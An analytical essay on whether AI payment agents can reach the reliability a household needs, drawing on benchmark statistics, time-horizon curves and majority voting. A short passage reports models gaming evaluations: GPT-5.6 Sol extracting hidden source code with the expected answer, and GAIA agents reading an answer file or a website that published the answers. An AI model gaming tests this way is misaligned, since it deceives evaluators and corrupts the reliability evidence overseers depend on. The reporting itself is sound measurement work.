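GPT-5.5 did better, with a discrimination score of 0.72, although that figure is rough because it is based on 26 tasks. With a score of 0.72, if the confidence scores of right and wrong payments follow two bell curves of equal width, a household that checked the 5% of payments with the lowest confidence would see about 21% of the errors. For an agent with a 0.1% error rate, 99.1% of errors need to be corrected, and to see that many, the household would have to check 94% of the payments.

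Catching 99.1% of errors by checking only 5% of payments would take a discrimination score of about 0.998. The highest score on Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA is 0.80.

Developers may be able to get better warnings by estimating uncertainty from a model's internal probabilities or by training a second model to predict failures. Rabanser and colleagues relied on the agent's own reports because most users of commercial models have no access to the internals. They also collected these reports after the agent had finished, whereas a payment agent would have to raise its doubts before submitting the transfer.

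### Whether agents are on track

Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan write in *New Paper*, their announcement of the study, that an agent working alone in a high-stakes setting would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being an issue. They don't think agents built on language models are on track for this. Even at 99.9%, the average consumer would still have several errors in a decade.

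The Princeton researchers also discuss the objection that they are too pessimistic, since a straight line through the reliability scores reaches 100% in about three years. They think a straight line is the wrong model because they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be about as hard as the last. Going from 99% to 99.9% would then be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

The reply is plausible, since a straight line would eventually pass 100%, which is impossible, but it doesn't establish how long each tenfold cut takes. As a rough guide, Gemini Flash's error rate on the airline tasks fell from 41% to 19% in the 13 months between the two versions, so it halved in about a year. At that pace, it would reach 0.1% in seven or eight years and 0.001% in about 14. An agent that pays routine bills starts from a lower error rate and would get there sooner. The pace could also change a great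 deal, and one pair of models is weak evidence for predicting it.

Another weakness of the straight-line projection is that the reliability score does not measure the share of tasks done correctly. An agent that always failed the same fifth of its tasks, and always correctly predicted those failures, could have a perfect reliability score with 80% accuracy.

### How many clean payments a proof takes

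Even if an agent reached 99.999% accuracy, a test like the Princeton one could not show it. Suppose an agent makes n payments in a test and gets none wrong. Its true error rate q may still be above zero, because an agent with error rate q has a probability of (1 − q)^n of making no errors. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of q that makes this probability 5%. An agent with any higher error rate would have less than a 5% chance of making no errors in the test.

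(1 − q)^n is approximately e^(−qn), and setting this equal to 0.05 gives qn = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. The bound is therefore about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If one payment in the test goes wrong, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

| Error rate to rule out | Payments needed with no errors | Payments needed with one error | Time for one average consumer with no errors |
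|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 6 months |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 5 years |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 53 years |
| 0.0009% | 330,000 | 520,000 | 580 years |

The last row is the error rate that gives a 95% chance of an error-free decade. No household can test its own agent to that standard. A provider with a million customers could, because together they would make 330,000 payments in about five hours. Checking whether all of them were right would take longer, since a missed payment may go unnoticed until the supplier sends a reminder.

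The test is also very hard to pass. An agent with an error rate right at the 0.0009% limit has only a 5% chance of making 330,000 payments without an error. For a 90% chance, its error rate would have to be about 28 times lower, or one error in 3.1 million payments. A company whose agent fails may be tempted to adjust it and try again. If it tested 20 versions that were all at the limit, there would be a 64% chance that at least one passed by luck.

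Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini described a less strict calculation in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). An observer who starts out knowing nothing about a program's failure rate, and then sees it run for some time without failing, should give it roughly even odds of running that long again without failing. For payments, if every error rate seemed equally likely at the start, the chance of m more clean payments after n clean ones is about n/(n + m).

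An agent that has made 5,640 payments without an error therefore has even odds of an error-free decade. For a 95% chance, it would need about 107,000 error-free payments. This is fewer than the 330,000 needed under the rule of three, because this calculation averages over all the error rates the agent might have, whereas under the rule of three the test must rule out every rate above the limit.

Engineers faced the same problem long before language models. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a single aircraft would have to fly for about 342,000 years without a catastrophic failure to show that it meets this standard. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that showing software meets such standards would take an impractical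 amount of testing. They argued that extrapolating from a program's improving record does not avoid the need for that testing.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, did the calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). About 1.09 people died for every 100 million miles driven on American roads, so driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to establish with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

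Payments are far easier to test than aircraft or cars, because 330,000 are enough and a large provider can collect that many quickly. Making sure the test payments resemble those the agent will make later is harder than collecting them.

### Why the evidence may not last

Rabanser and colleagues point out that classical reliability engineering requires a clear definition of failure, a known mix of tasks and stated operating conditions, and that general-purpose agents have none of these. Payments come closer to meeting the first two requirements, because a bank's ledger usually shows whether a payment was wrong and a household's bills are similar from month to month.

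However, similar bills make the test weaker than it looks. Suppose that 585 average consumers use an agent for a year and make the 330,000 payments without an error. If each of them pays 40 different payees, and the agent gets any given payee either always right or always wrong, the repeat payments add no information, so the test contains only 23,400 separate trials. It rules out only error rates above 0.013%, which is 14 times the limit.

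Operating conditions, including the model, are a bigger problem because they change. Princeton University's submission on security risks, *RFC AI Agent Security*, warns that a more accurate new model may be no more consistent, robust or well calibrated than its predecessor, and may be less so. Princeton found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. A clean record with the old model is some evidence about the new one, but it is hard to say how much. If a provider changes models every three months and restarts the count each time, it needs about 2,340 average consumers to collect 330,000 payments per quarter, and it would have its result only as the next model arrived.

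The provider might get an answer in hours instead of months by replaying old payments. It would give the new model copies of past invoices and bank pages, then compare the transfers the model attempts with the correct ones, without moving any money. But the copies would not include next year's invoices or web pages.

Even a few unfamiliar pages can push an agent's error rate above the 0.0009% limit. If redesigned websites affect one payment in a thousand, and the agent gets 5% of those payments wrong, these errors alone give an overall rate of 0.005%, more than five times the limit. The Princeton tests of changed formats are too small to detect an effect of this size, and the researchers say the tests leave out larger disruptions, such as a new version of the software through which an agent reaches a service.

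Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key also weaken the evidence. The original airline set had 50 tasks, and other researchers found problems in 24 of them. According to Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for the corrected set, some answers required the agent to cancel flights against the airline's policy, and some tasks were impossible because they referred to past dates. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.8% on the original set and 71.8% on the other 26 tasks.

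A test for very rare errors needs a very accurate answer key. If one answer in 10,000 in the key is wrong, a perfect agent will appear to fail 33 of 330,000 payments. A person can review those 33 and clear the agent. But if the agent makes the same mistake as the answer key, the test counts the payment as correct and nobody reviews it.

Agents can also pass a test by finding the answers. When the Princeton researchers audited their GAIA software, they found that agents had access to a file containing the correct answers and in many cases had gone straight to a website that published them. They have since blocked both. Princeton's *TAU-bench Airline* page records that Princeton withdrew one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's worked examples included tasks from the test.

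Real payments have no answer key to leak, and suppliers' records show whether they were paid correctly. But a provider that tests its agent on real payments finds many errors only after a customer's money has gone to the wrong place.

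## Success rates on longer tasks: time horizons and the half-life dispute

An error rate of one in 100,000 is far too low to detect in a test of ordinary size. One shortcut is to give agents harder tasks, where they fail often enough to count, and use the results to estimate how rarely they would fail at easy ones. The best-known measurements of this kind come from the research organisation METR, which ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled human. Agents succeed less often as the tasks get longer. Extending this curve towards shorter tasks gives an estimated success rate for tasks as short as paying a bill.

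### How METR fits the curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which the agent has a given chance of success, such as 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so it measures difficulty. The agent usually finishes several times faster.

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks it relies mainly on experts' estimates. It then runs each agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line falling from 100% to zero, with the logarithm of the human time along the bottom. The chance of success on a task of length t is

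1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. At t = h the chance is one half. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^β has to equal 1/4, so with β = 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. Successes and failures also clustered by task when agents repeated business tasks twenty times.

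METR measures time horizons on self-contained, mostly technical tasks that a program can grade. It expects horizons for other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a horizon measured on software is weak evidence of how well an agent would handle a household's bills.

### The latest horizons

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR writes that the interval is so wide partly because the best models now solve nearly everything in the test. She adds that there are few of the longest tasks, and that how long they take humans is often a guess. Of the 228 tasks in the current set, which METR (2026) introduced in January, 31 take a human eight hours or more, and only five of those have measured times.

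METR added Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, to its list in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Blockchain News, a trade news site, reports the model's 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR (2026) counted cheating as failure, as it normally does, the 50% horizon was 11.3 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Later models are stronger still. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

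The pace of improvement is more certain than the horizons themselves. In METR's first study, from March 2025, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error in those times as large as the usual difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

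Real work may also be harder than the test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam compares the 80% horizons projected for current models from METR's results with company data. The projected horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports from its own internal use and 41 times as long as Google's.

### A half-life for agents

METR's curve describes how success falls with length without explaining why. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, proposed an explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far it has got. Radioactive atoms decay in this way, and the 50% horizon is then the agent's half-life. The chance of success on a task of length t is

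2^(−t/h)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

The model would make sense if a long task were a chain of small ones and failing any of them meant failing the whole task. It would also imply that agents are poor at recovering from their mistakes. Under the model, the horizon at any success rate p is ln(p)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, which gives about a third of its length for 80%, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%. Each further nine of reliability (99.9%, 99.99% and so on) divides the horizon by about ten.

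METR had measured time horizons of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model. Their ratio, 0.25, is fairly close to the predicted 0.32, given how noisy the results were. Ord judged that his curve, which has one adjustable number instead of two, fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve.

If horizons double every seven months, they grow tenfold in about two years, or a little over three doublings. Each tenfold increase adds a nine to the success rate on tasks of a given length, for example raising it from 99% to 99.9%. At that pace, an agent would reach 99.999% on those tasks about nine years after it reached 50%.

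Human success rates fell more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting their mistakes. He thought the result could also be explained by the data pooling people of different ability, because a mixture of different constant hazards looks like a falling hazard.

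### The case for a falling hazard

In January 2026, Gus Hamilton refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for the lifetimes of machine parts. It adds a shape parameter, κ, to Ord's formula:

2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, the hazard is constant, as in Ord's model. If κ is above 1, the hazard rises as the task goes on, as it does for a part that wears out. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute. Hamilton found κ values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for humans.

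In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dated February 2026, Ord changed his mind and wrote that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. He was persuaded because the curve's shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model, which means the hazard falls as a task goes on. The better fit alone would not have convinced him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. As models improved over the years, their hazard became lower throughout the task but still fell at much the same rate.

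The Weibull curve with a falling hazard and the constant-hazard curve pass through the same 50% point. The Weibull curve predicts higher success rates for tasks longer than the 50% horizon and lower rates for shorter ones. Payments are far shorter than the 50% horizon, so a falling hazard means a lower predicted success rate for them.

The data did not determine which curve to use. METR's logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord slightly preferred the Weibull because he found it more plausible before considering the data. The Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic curve's, and Ord called horizons at that level "deeply uncertain".

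### Falling hazards and mixed tasks

Ord had also warned, in a footnote to his first essay, that if some tasks are harder per minute than others, an agent's hazard could be constant on each task and still seem to fall overall.

Suppose half of an agent's tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 160 minutes. The agent fails 27% of all tasks in the first ten minutes. Of the tasks still going, it fails 20% in the next ten minutes and 14% in the ten after that, and the rate eventually settles at about 4% per ten minutes. The rate falls because the hard tasks tend to fail early, leaving mostly easy ones, and not because the agent becomes more careful.

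Ruiqi Zhao, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) that when tasks can differ in difficulty, a fitted shape is only a lower limit on the shape within a task. A fitted Weibull shape of 0.7 is compatible with a within-task shape of 0.7 (a falling hazard), 1 (a constant hazard) or 2 (a rising hazard). More data of the same kind would not distinguish between them, because all three can produce exactly the same curve. Hamilton's results therefore don't show that agents get safer as a task goes on.

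Running each task twice can show how the hazard changes during a task, if we compare how the chances of one success and of two successes fall with task length. Suppose that a task of difficulty Z and length t has a success chance of e^(−Z(t/s)^k), where s is a fixed time scale and k describes how the hazard changes during the task. The chance of two successes is that number squared, e^(−2Z(t/s)^k), which is also the chance of one success on a task of the same difficulty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. With a constant hazard (k = 1), two successes on one-hour tasks are therefore as likely as one success on two-hour tasks. The equivalent length is about 85 minutes if k = 2 and four hours if k = 0.5.

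This calculation depends on three conditions. The two runs must be independent once the task is fixed, and long tasks must have the same mixture of difficulties as short ones. The first steps of a long task must also be as hard as they would be if they were the whole task, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. Researchers usually cannot tell that the prefix assumption is false from data that record only whether the agent finished, because harder early steps in longer tasks and a rising hazard would both make success fall faster with length.

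Under these conditions, Zhao reanalysed METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In METR's older task set, results for all five leading models leaned towards a rising hazard. In the current set, results for nine of ten models did so in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. Even the stronger results could simply reflect longer tasks being harder from the first minute.

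### The same steps inside a longer task

Zhao tested the prefix assumption with chains of simple arithmetic. A model gets a starting digit and two lists of numbers. At each step, it multiplies the current value by the next number in one list and adds the next number in the other. For example, if the current value is 2, multiplying by 3 and adding 1 gives 7. The problems keep every value between 0 and 9, so the numbers don't get bigger in later steps. The 24-step problem is the first half of the 48-step problem.

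In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, attempted 100 such problems eight times each at 24 and 48 steps. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to 48 steps, a gap of 15.5 percentage points. Two further experiments on new problems, one of them run under two settings, gave gaps of 14.0, 12.8 and 9.5 points. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 31.5 points.

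Most of Qwen's extra errors came near the halfway point. In one experiment, when the task ended at step 24, 1.8% of the runs that were correct through step 18 failed in steps 19 to 24. When the task continued to step 48, 13.4% failed in those same steps.

The longer lists in the prompt seem to be the main cause. When Qwen received the long lists but had to calculate only the first 24 values, its accuracy was still 11.5 points lower than with short lists and the same instruction. The long lists added only 144 tokens, the word fragments that models read. For gpt-oss-20b, the lists explained about half of the gap, and asking for more steps also lowered accuracy.

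When Zhao gave Qwen steps 25 to 48 as a new 24-step task, starting from the correct value at step 24, Qwen's error rate returned to the level of a short task. These experiments used small models doing arithmetic, without tools or web pages, so the size of the effect may be quite different for a payment agent. But they show that the prefix assumption can fail by a wide margin.

### Payments as short tasks begun afresh

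In METR's sense, a decade of payments is many short tasks rather than one long task. METR gives the example of a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems, which it would count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

If each of the average consumer's 5,640 payments takes a person two minutes, they add up to 188 hours of work. With a constant hazard, an agent with a 50% horizon of 24 hours has a 0.4% chance of getting through those 188 hours without a failure, however the work is divided. With a Weibull shape of 0.7, it would have a 5% chance of finishing a single 188-hour task, but practically no chance of making 5,640 separate payments without an error, because each payment would put it back at the start of a task, where the hazard is highest.

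Even if Hamilton's reading is right, a falling hazard would not help a household, because the agent would never stay in one task long enough to benefit from it.

Zhao's experiments suggest that short tasks also have an advantage. An agent that starts each bill afresh doesn't have to find the right amount among a year of old invoices. Giving it only the current bill and a checked record of past payments probably makes sense, since Qwen did better with a correct starting value and short lists.

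### From 50% to 99.999%

In Ord's model, the horizon at 99.999% accuracy is ln(0.99999)/ln(0.5) times the 50% horizon, or about 1/69,000 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 24 hours could then handle, at that accuracy, a task that takes a human 1.2 seconds. A Weibull curve raises the same fraction to the power 1/κ, where κ is the curve's shape parameter. If κ is 0.7, the fraction falls to 1/8,200,000 and the task shrinks to 0.01 seconds.

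The table repeats the calculation for METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and gives the number of errors each curve predicts over a decade of two-minute payments.

| 50% horizon | Longest task at 99.999%, constant hazard | Longest task at 99.999%, Weibull shape 0.7 | Expected errors in 5,640 payments, constant hazard | Expected errors in 5,640 payments, Weibull shape 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.3 hours (cheating counts as failure) | 0.6 seconds | 0.005 seconds | 12 | 66 |
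| 24 hours (example) | 1.2 seconds | 0.01 seconds | 5.4 | 39 |
| 71 hours (runs with cheating left out) | 3.7 seconds | 0.03 seconds | 1.8 | 18 |
| 270 hours (cheating counts as success) | 14 seconds | 0.12 seconds | 0.5 | 7 |

Starting from the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview instead gives 0.5 seconds with a constant hazard and 0.007 seconds with the Weibull curve.

The Weibull curve must be wrong in some way at very high success rates. Taken literally, it would rule out payment agents for a long time, because an agent would need a 50% horizon of about 274,000 hours, or 137 working years, before it could make a two-minute bill payment with 99.999% reliability. But the same method gives absurd results for people. With a 50% horizon of an hour and a half and Hamilton's shape of 0.37, a skilled professional's 99% horizon would be 0.06 seconds and the 99.999% horizon less than a billionth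 of a second. People do many things that take longer than that and almost never get them wrong.

The choice of curve also matters more than the choice of agent. The horizon grows 24-fold from the first row of the table to the last. Switching curves changes the 99.999% horizon by a factor of 119, even though both curves fit the middle of the data reasonably well.

METR's data can't decide between them at error rates this low. Even if an agent succeeded in six independent runs of each of the 228 tasks, or 1,368 runs in total, the rule of three would exclude only error rates above 0.2%, which is about 200 times the rate in question. A single broken task that no agent could solve would limit an otherwise perfect agent to a 99.6% success rate. METR gives similar reasons for not publishing even a 99% horizon. It says that estimating one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, which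 are hard to design and time.

The predictions for two-minute payments are less extreme because METR's set contains tasks that short. The two curves still differ by a factor of six to fifteen, and both assume that a task's difficulty for an agent changes smoothly with the time a person needs to do it. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) dropped that assumption, using the same 228 tasks and 26 models. It found that difficulty for the models hardly changed between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks, and rose steadily only outside that range. So an agent may be almost as likely to get a two-minute bill payment wrong as half an hour of paperwork.

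## A million steps without an error: how far repetition and voting can go

A system that runs each step several times and compares the answers can make almost no errors, even if the agent it uses gets one step in a hundred wrong. In 2025, researchers used this method with a small language model to complete more than a million steps without an error. Their experiment is the best evidence that making payments for a decade doesn't require a near-perfect model.

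### Small gains in accuracy and long runs of steps

An agent that gets each step right with probability p gets H steps in a row right with probability p^H. Setting p^H equal to a chosen chance of success, s, and taking logarithms gives the number of steps it can complete with that chance:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests of short tasks make progress look slower than it is. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to a test score, but the longest task an agent can complete half the time grows from 69 steps to 693. Like the formula for payments, this one assumes that accuracy stays constant and errors are not repaired.

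Sinha and colleagues then tested whether accuracy stays constant. They gave models a list of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right nearly every time. But even the best of them, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

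Accuracy per turn fell as the record of earlier answers grew, and it fell further if that record contained mistakes. The researchers tested the effect of mistakes by replacing a model's earlier answers with invented ones and varying the share that were wrong. After a clean record, the largest models were almost perfect at turn 100, but they did worse as the share of wrong answers rose. This may be because models learn to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, so a record full of mistakes makes further mistakes likely.

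Telling ordinary models to reason in writing before each answer did not remove this effect. But the versions of Qwen3 that Alibaba had trained to reason were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were right or wrong. Deleting older turns also helped, which is another reason to start afresh with each bill.

Reasoning models could also do many more additions in a single turn. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 with an 80% chance of a correct total, compared with 432 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. If its accuracy was constant, GPT-5 made one error in about 9,800 additions. A household that wants a 50% chance of an error-free decade needs an error rate of no more than one in 81,000 actions, so GPT-5's rate was about eight times too high. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models probably do better. But looking up a number and adding it is easier than most of the work in paying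 a bill.

### How the million-step experiment worked

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The solver must move a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. Leading models had usually failed beyond five or six disks when they tried to write out a whole solution at once.

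The researchers, most of them at the technology company Cognizant, made every move a separate task. Each call to the model contained the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. The model returned its move and the resulting position, which the software passed to the next call. No call included the history of earlier moves, so the input didn't grow as the puzzle went on.

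The experiment used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. On its own, the model got about one move in 1,000 wrong, which would produce about 1,000 errors in the full solution. To prevent this, the software kept collecting answers for each move until one had three more votes than any other.

The software also discarded answers that were in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens. Very long answers usually came from a model repeating its reasoning, and about one in ten was wrong. They were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding suspect answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong, which are the most dangerous errors for a voting system.

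The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. This took more than three million calls to the model, nearly all for the first three votes on each move. The researchers estimated that using this small model saved thousands of dollars compared with the other commercial models they considered.

One move needed 18 votes. In both competing wrong answers, the model had read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, so it took disk 14 to be on top instead of disk 2. The two answers described the resulting position differently, which split the wrong votes. If they had matched, the vote would have been closer.

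Any programmer could solve this puzzle perfectly with a few lines of code. Meyerson and colleagues accept this and say they chose the puzzle to test whether a model can follow clear instructions for a very long time. They also gave the model the solution method, so the experiment provides little evidence about tasks in which the agent must work out what to do.

### The arithmetic of voting

Suppose that a question has two possible answers and that each vote is independent and right with probability p. Voting continues until one answer leads by k votes. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and every wrong vote for a right one. In the new sequence, the wrong answer wins. The original contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as its mirror image. Every winning sequence has such a mirror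 image, so the probability that the right answer wins is

p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

For p = 99%, this gives the following results.

| Lead required | Chance that the wrong answer wins | Average number of votes | Expected errors in 5,640 payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 | 56 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 3.1 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 4.1 | 0.00006 |

The household limit for a 95% chance of an error-free decade is one wrong payment in 110,000. An agent that gets 99% of payments right would have an error rate of one-ninth of this limit if it worked out each payment repeatedly until one answer led by three votes, which would take about three tries.

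If the 99% refers to single actions and the agent votes on each of the ten actions in a payment, a lead of three votes gives a 94.4% chance of an error-free decade. A lead of four raises that to more than 99.9%. At this accuracy, a task a hundred times as long requires a lead only one vote larger. In theory, voting therefore solves the household's problem for about four times the cost of running the model once.

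### A shorter puzzle that defeated voting

By this formula, requiring a larger lead makes the right answer less likely to win when the model is wrong more often than right. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right, the right answer wins 23% of the time with a lead of three, and less than 2% of the time with a lead of ten.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of coloured pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. They also treated each move as a separate task and required a lead of three votes. OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with 11 pieces of each colour, 16% with 12 and none with 13, even though the largest of these puzzles takes only 195 moves.

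The model almost never failed on most moves, but it got a few wrong more than half the time. On two of the hardest moves, its main mistake was leaving a piece out of a long row of identical pieces when it wrote down the new position. A payment agent might similarly drop a zero from an account number with several zeros in a row. Ordinary software can catch most such slips in an international bank account number, because the number includes check digits.

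Pushkin and Abbé reduced the problem by having the model predict eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, and pooling the predictions for the next move. Success rates rose to 100%, 56% and 76% for the three sizes. They also found that different models did poorly on largely different moves, so a mixture of models might do better than copies of one model.

### Voting on invoices

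In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) applied voting to business documents, including invoices. Their company, Lyzr, sells software for building agents. In one example, five agents checked a $47,832.15 invoice against a contract. All five agreed on each of the first six steps. On the seventh, one agent added up a column wrongly and the others outvoted it. The system found an overcharge of $234.18.

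The paper reports 3.4 errors per million actions with up to 13 votes from models that are each wrong 5% of the time. Its appendix calculates this rate from the formula for independent votes rather than by counting observed errors.

The errors were not independent. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between different families of models, where 0 means that the models' errors are unrelated and 1 means that the models always fail together. With that correlation, their formula for correlated errors gives an error rate of about 0.4%, more than a thousand times the reported rate. If 0.4% of payments went wrong, the average consumer would have 23 wrong payments in a decade. Solved correctly for 13 votes, the formula gives a maximum tolerable correlation of about 0.00005, not the 0.99 that they state.

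### Errors that every copy makes

A correlation of 0.08 does so much damage because voting cannot remove a shared error, a mistake that several copies of a model make together due to the same weakness. Suppose one bill in 1,000 shows last month's balance where the amount due normally appears. Every copy reads the same wrong amount, so the vote is unanimous. Even if voting removed every other error, the error rate could not fall below 0.1%, or 5.6 wrong payments in a decade.

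More generally, a theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) shows that as the number of voters grows, the error rate of a majority vote approaches the share of cases in which a single voter is more likely to be wrong than right. With enough voters, errors almost disappear on a bill that the agent misreads 40% of the time but become nearly certain on one that it misreads 60% of the time.

The same limit applies to the business tasks that agents repeated twenty times. Voting would almost certainly not have helped Claude Opus 5 with the tasks it failed every time. Voting could help Kimi-K3 more, since it solved most tasks on some attempts but not others, if the software compared the planned changes before making any of them.

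Asking the same model a question several times helps very little when the question calls for judgement. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models, which had to approve or reject factual claims, maths solutions, programs and answers to trick questions. When the same model judged an item several times, the median correlation between its errors was 1.00, and a majority of three votes was hardly better than a single vote.

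Votes from different model families had a correlation of about 0.6. Li and Hai give a formula for the error rate that remains with an unlimited number of equally accurate, equally correlated voters:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is the accuracy of one voter, ρ is the correlation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the area under a bell curve up to a given point. With p = 99% and ρ = 0.6, the remaining error rate is 0.13%, about a seventh of one voter's rate but still 7.5 errors in a decade. The estimate is rough because Li and Hai measured the correlation on tests that the models often failed, and the correlation may differ for routine bills.

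### How much different models help

Asking different models is better than asking one model repeatedly, but a large panel provides much less independent evidence than its size suggests. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates, and thirty answers from different models were equivalent to only about 1.65 independent answers.

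Models can also agree on a wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice legal questions. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

No vote can choose the right answer if none of the models gives it. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that 67 models all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. With so few shared failures, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. A standard statistical model based on how often pairs of models fail together predicted about 2%, so measuring pairs can make a large panel look safer than it is.

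A company might use a second model just to check the first. If the two accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula to separate chance overlap from shared weakness. Suppose two models each accept 1% of fake bills. If their errors were independent, both would accept 0.01% of them. The researchers found a correlation of 0.36 within model families when they read verdicts from the models' internal activity. At that correlation, both models would accept 0.37% of the fake bills. At the correlation of 0.26 found between families, both would accept 0.27%.

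In the experiments, choosing a checker from another model family made almost no difference. With one method of reading the verdicts, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With another method, the shares were 8.4% and 8.9%, respectively.

Asking a question in two opposite ways can expose some shared errors. If two models agree that a bill is unpaid and also agree that it is paid, they share an error that the software can detect without having the correct answer. In the models' direct answers, contradictions like this revealed between 30% and 78% of shared errors. In the rest, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

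### Which parts of paying a bill suit voting

Copying the amount, due date and account number from an invoice is like making a move in the Hanoi puzzle. Everything the agent needs is on the page, there is one right answer, and a program can check whether two answers match exactly. Voting should therefore work well, except on the occasional invoice whose layout causes every copy of the agent to misread it. Once ordinary software has the numbers, it can compare the amount with last month's and check that the balance is large enough, so these steps need no voting.

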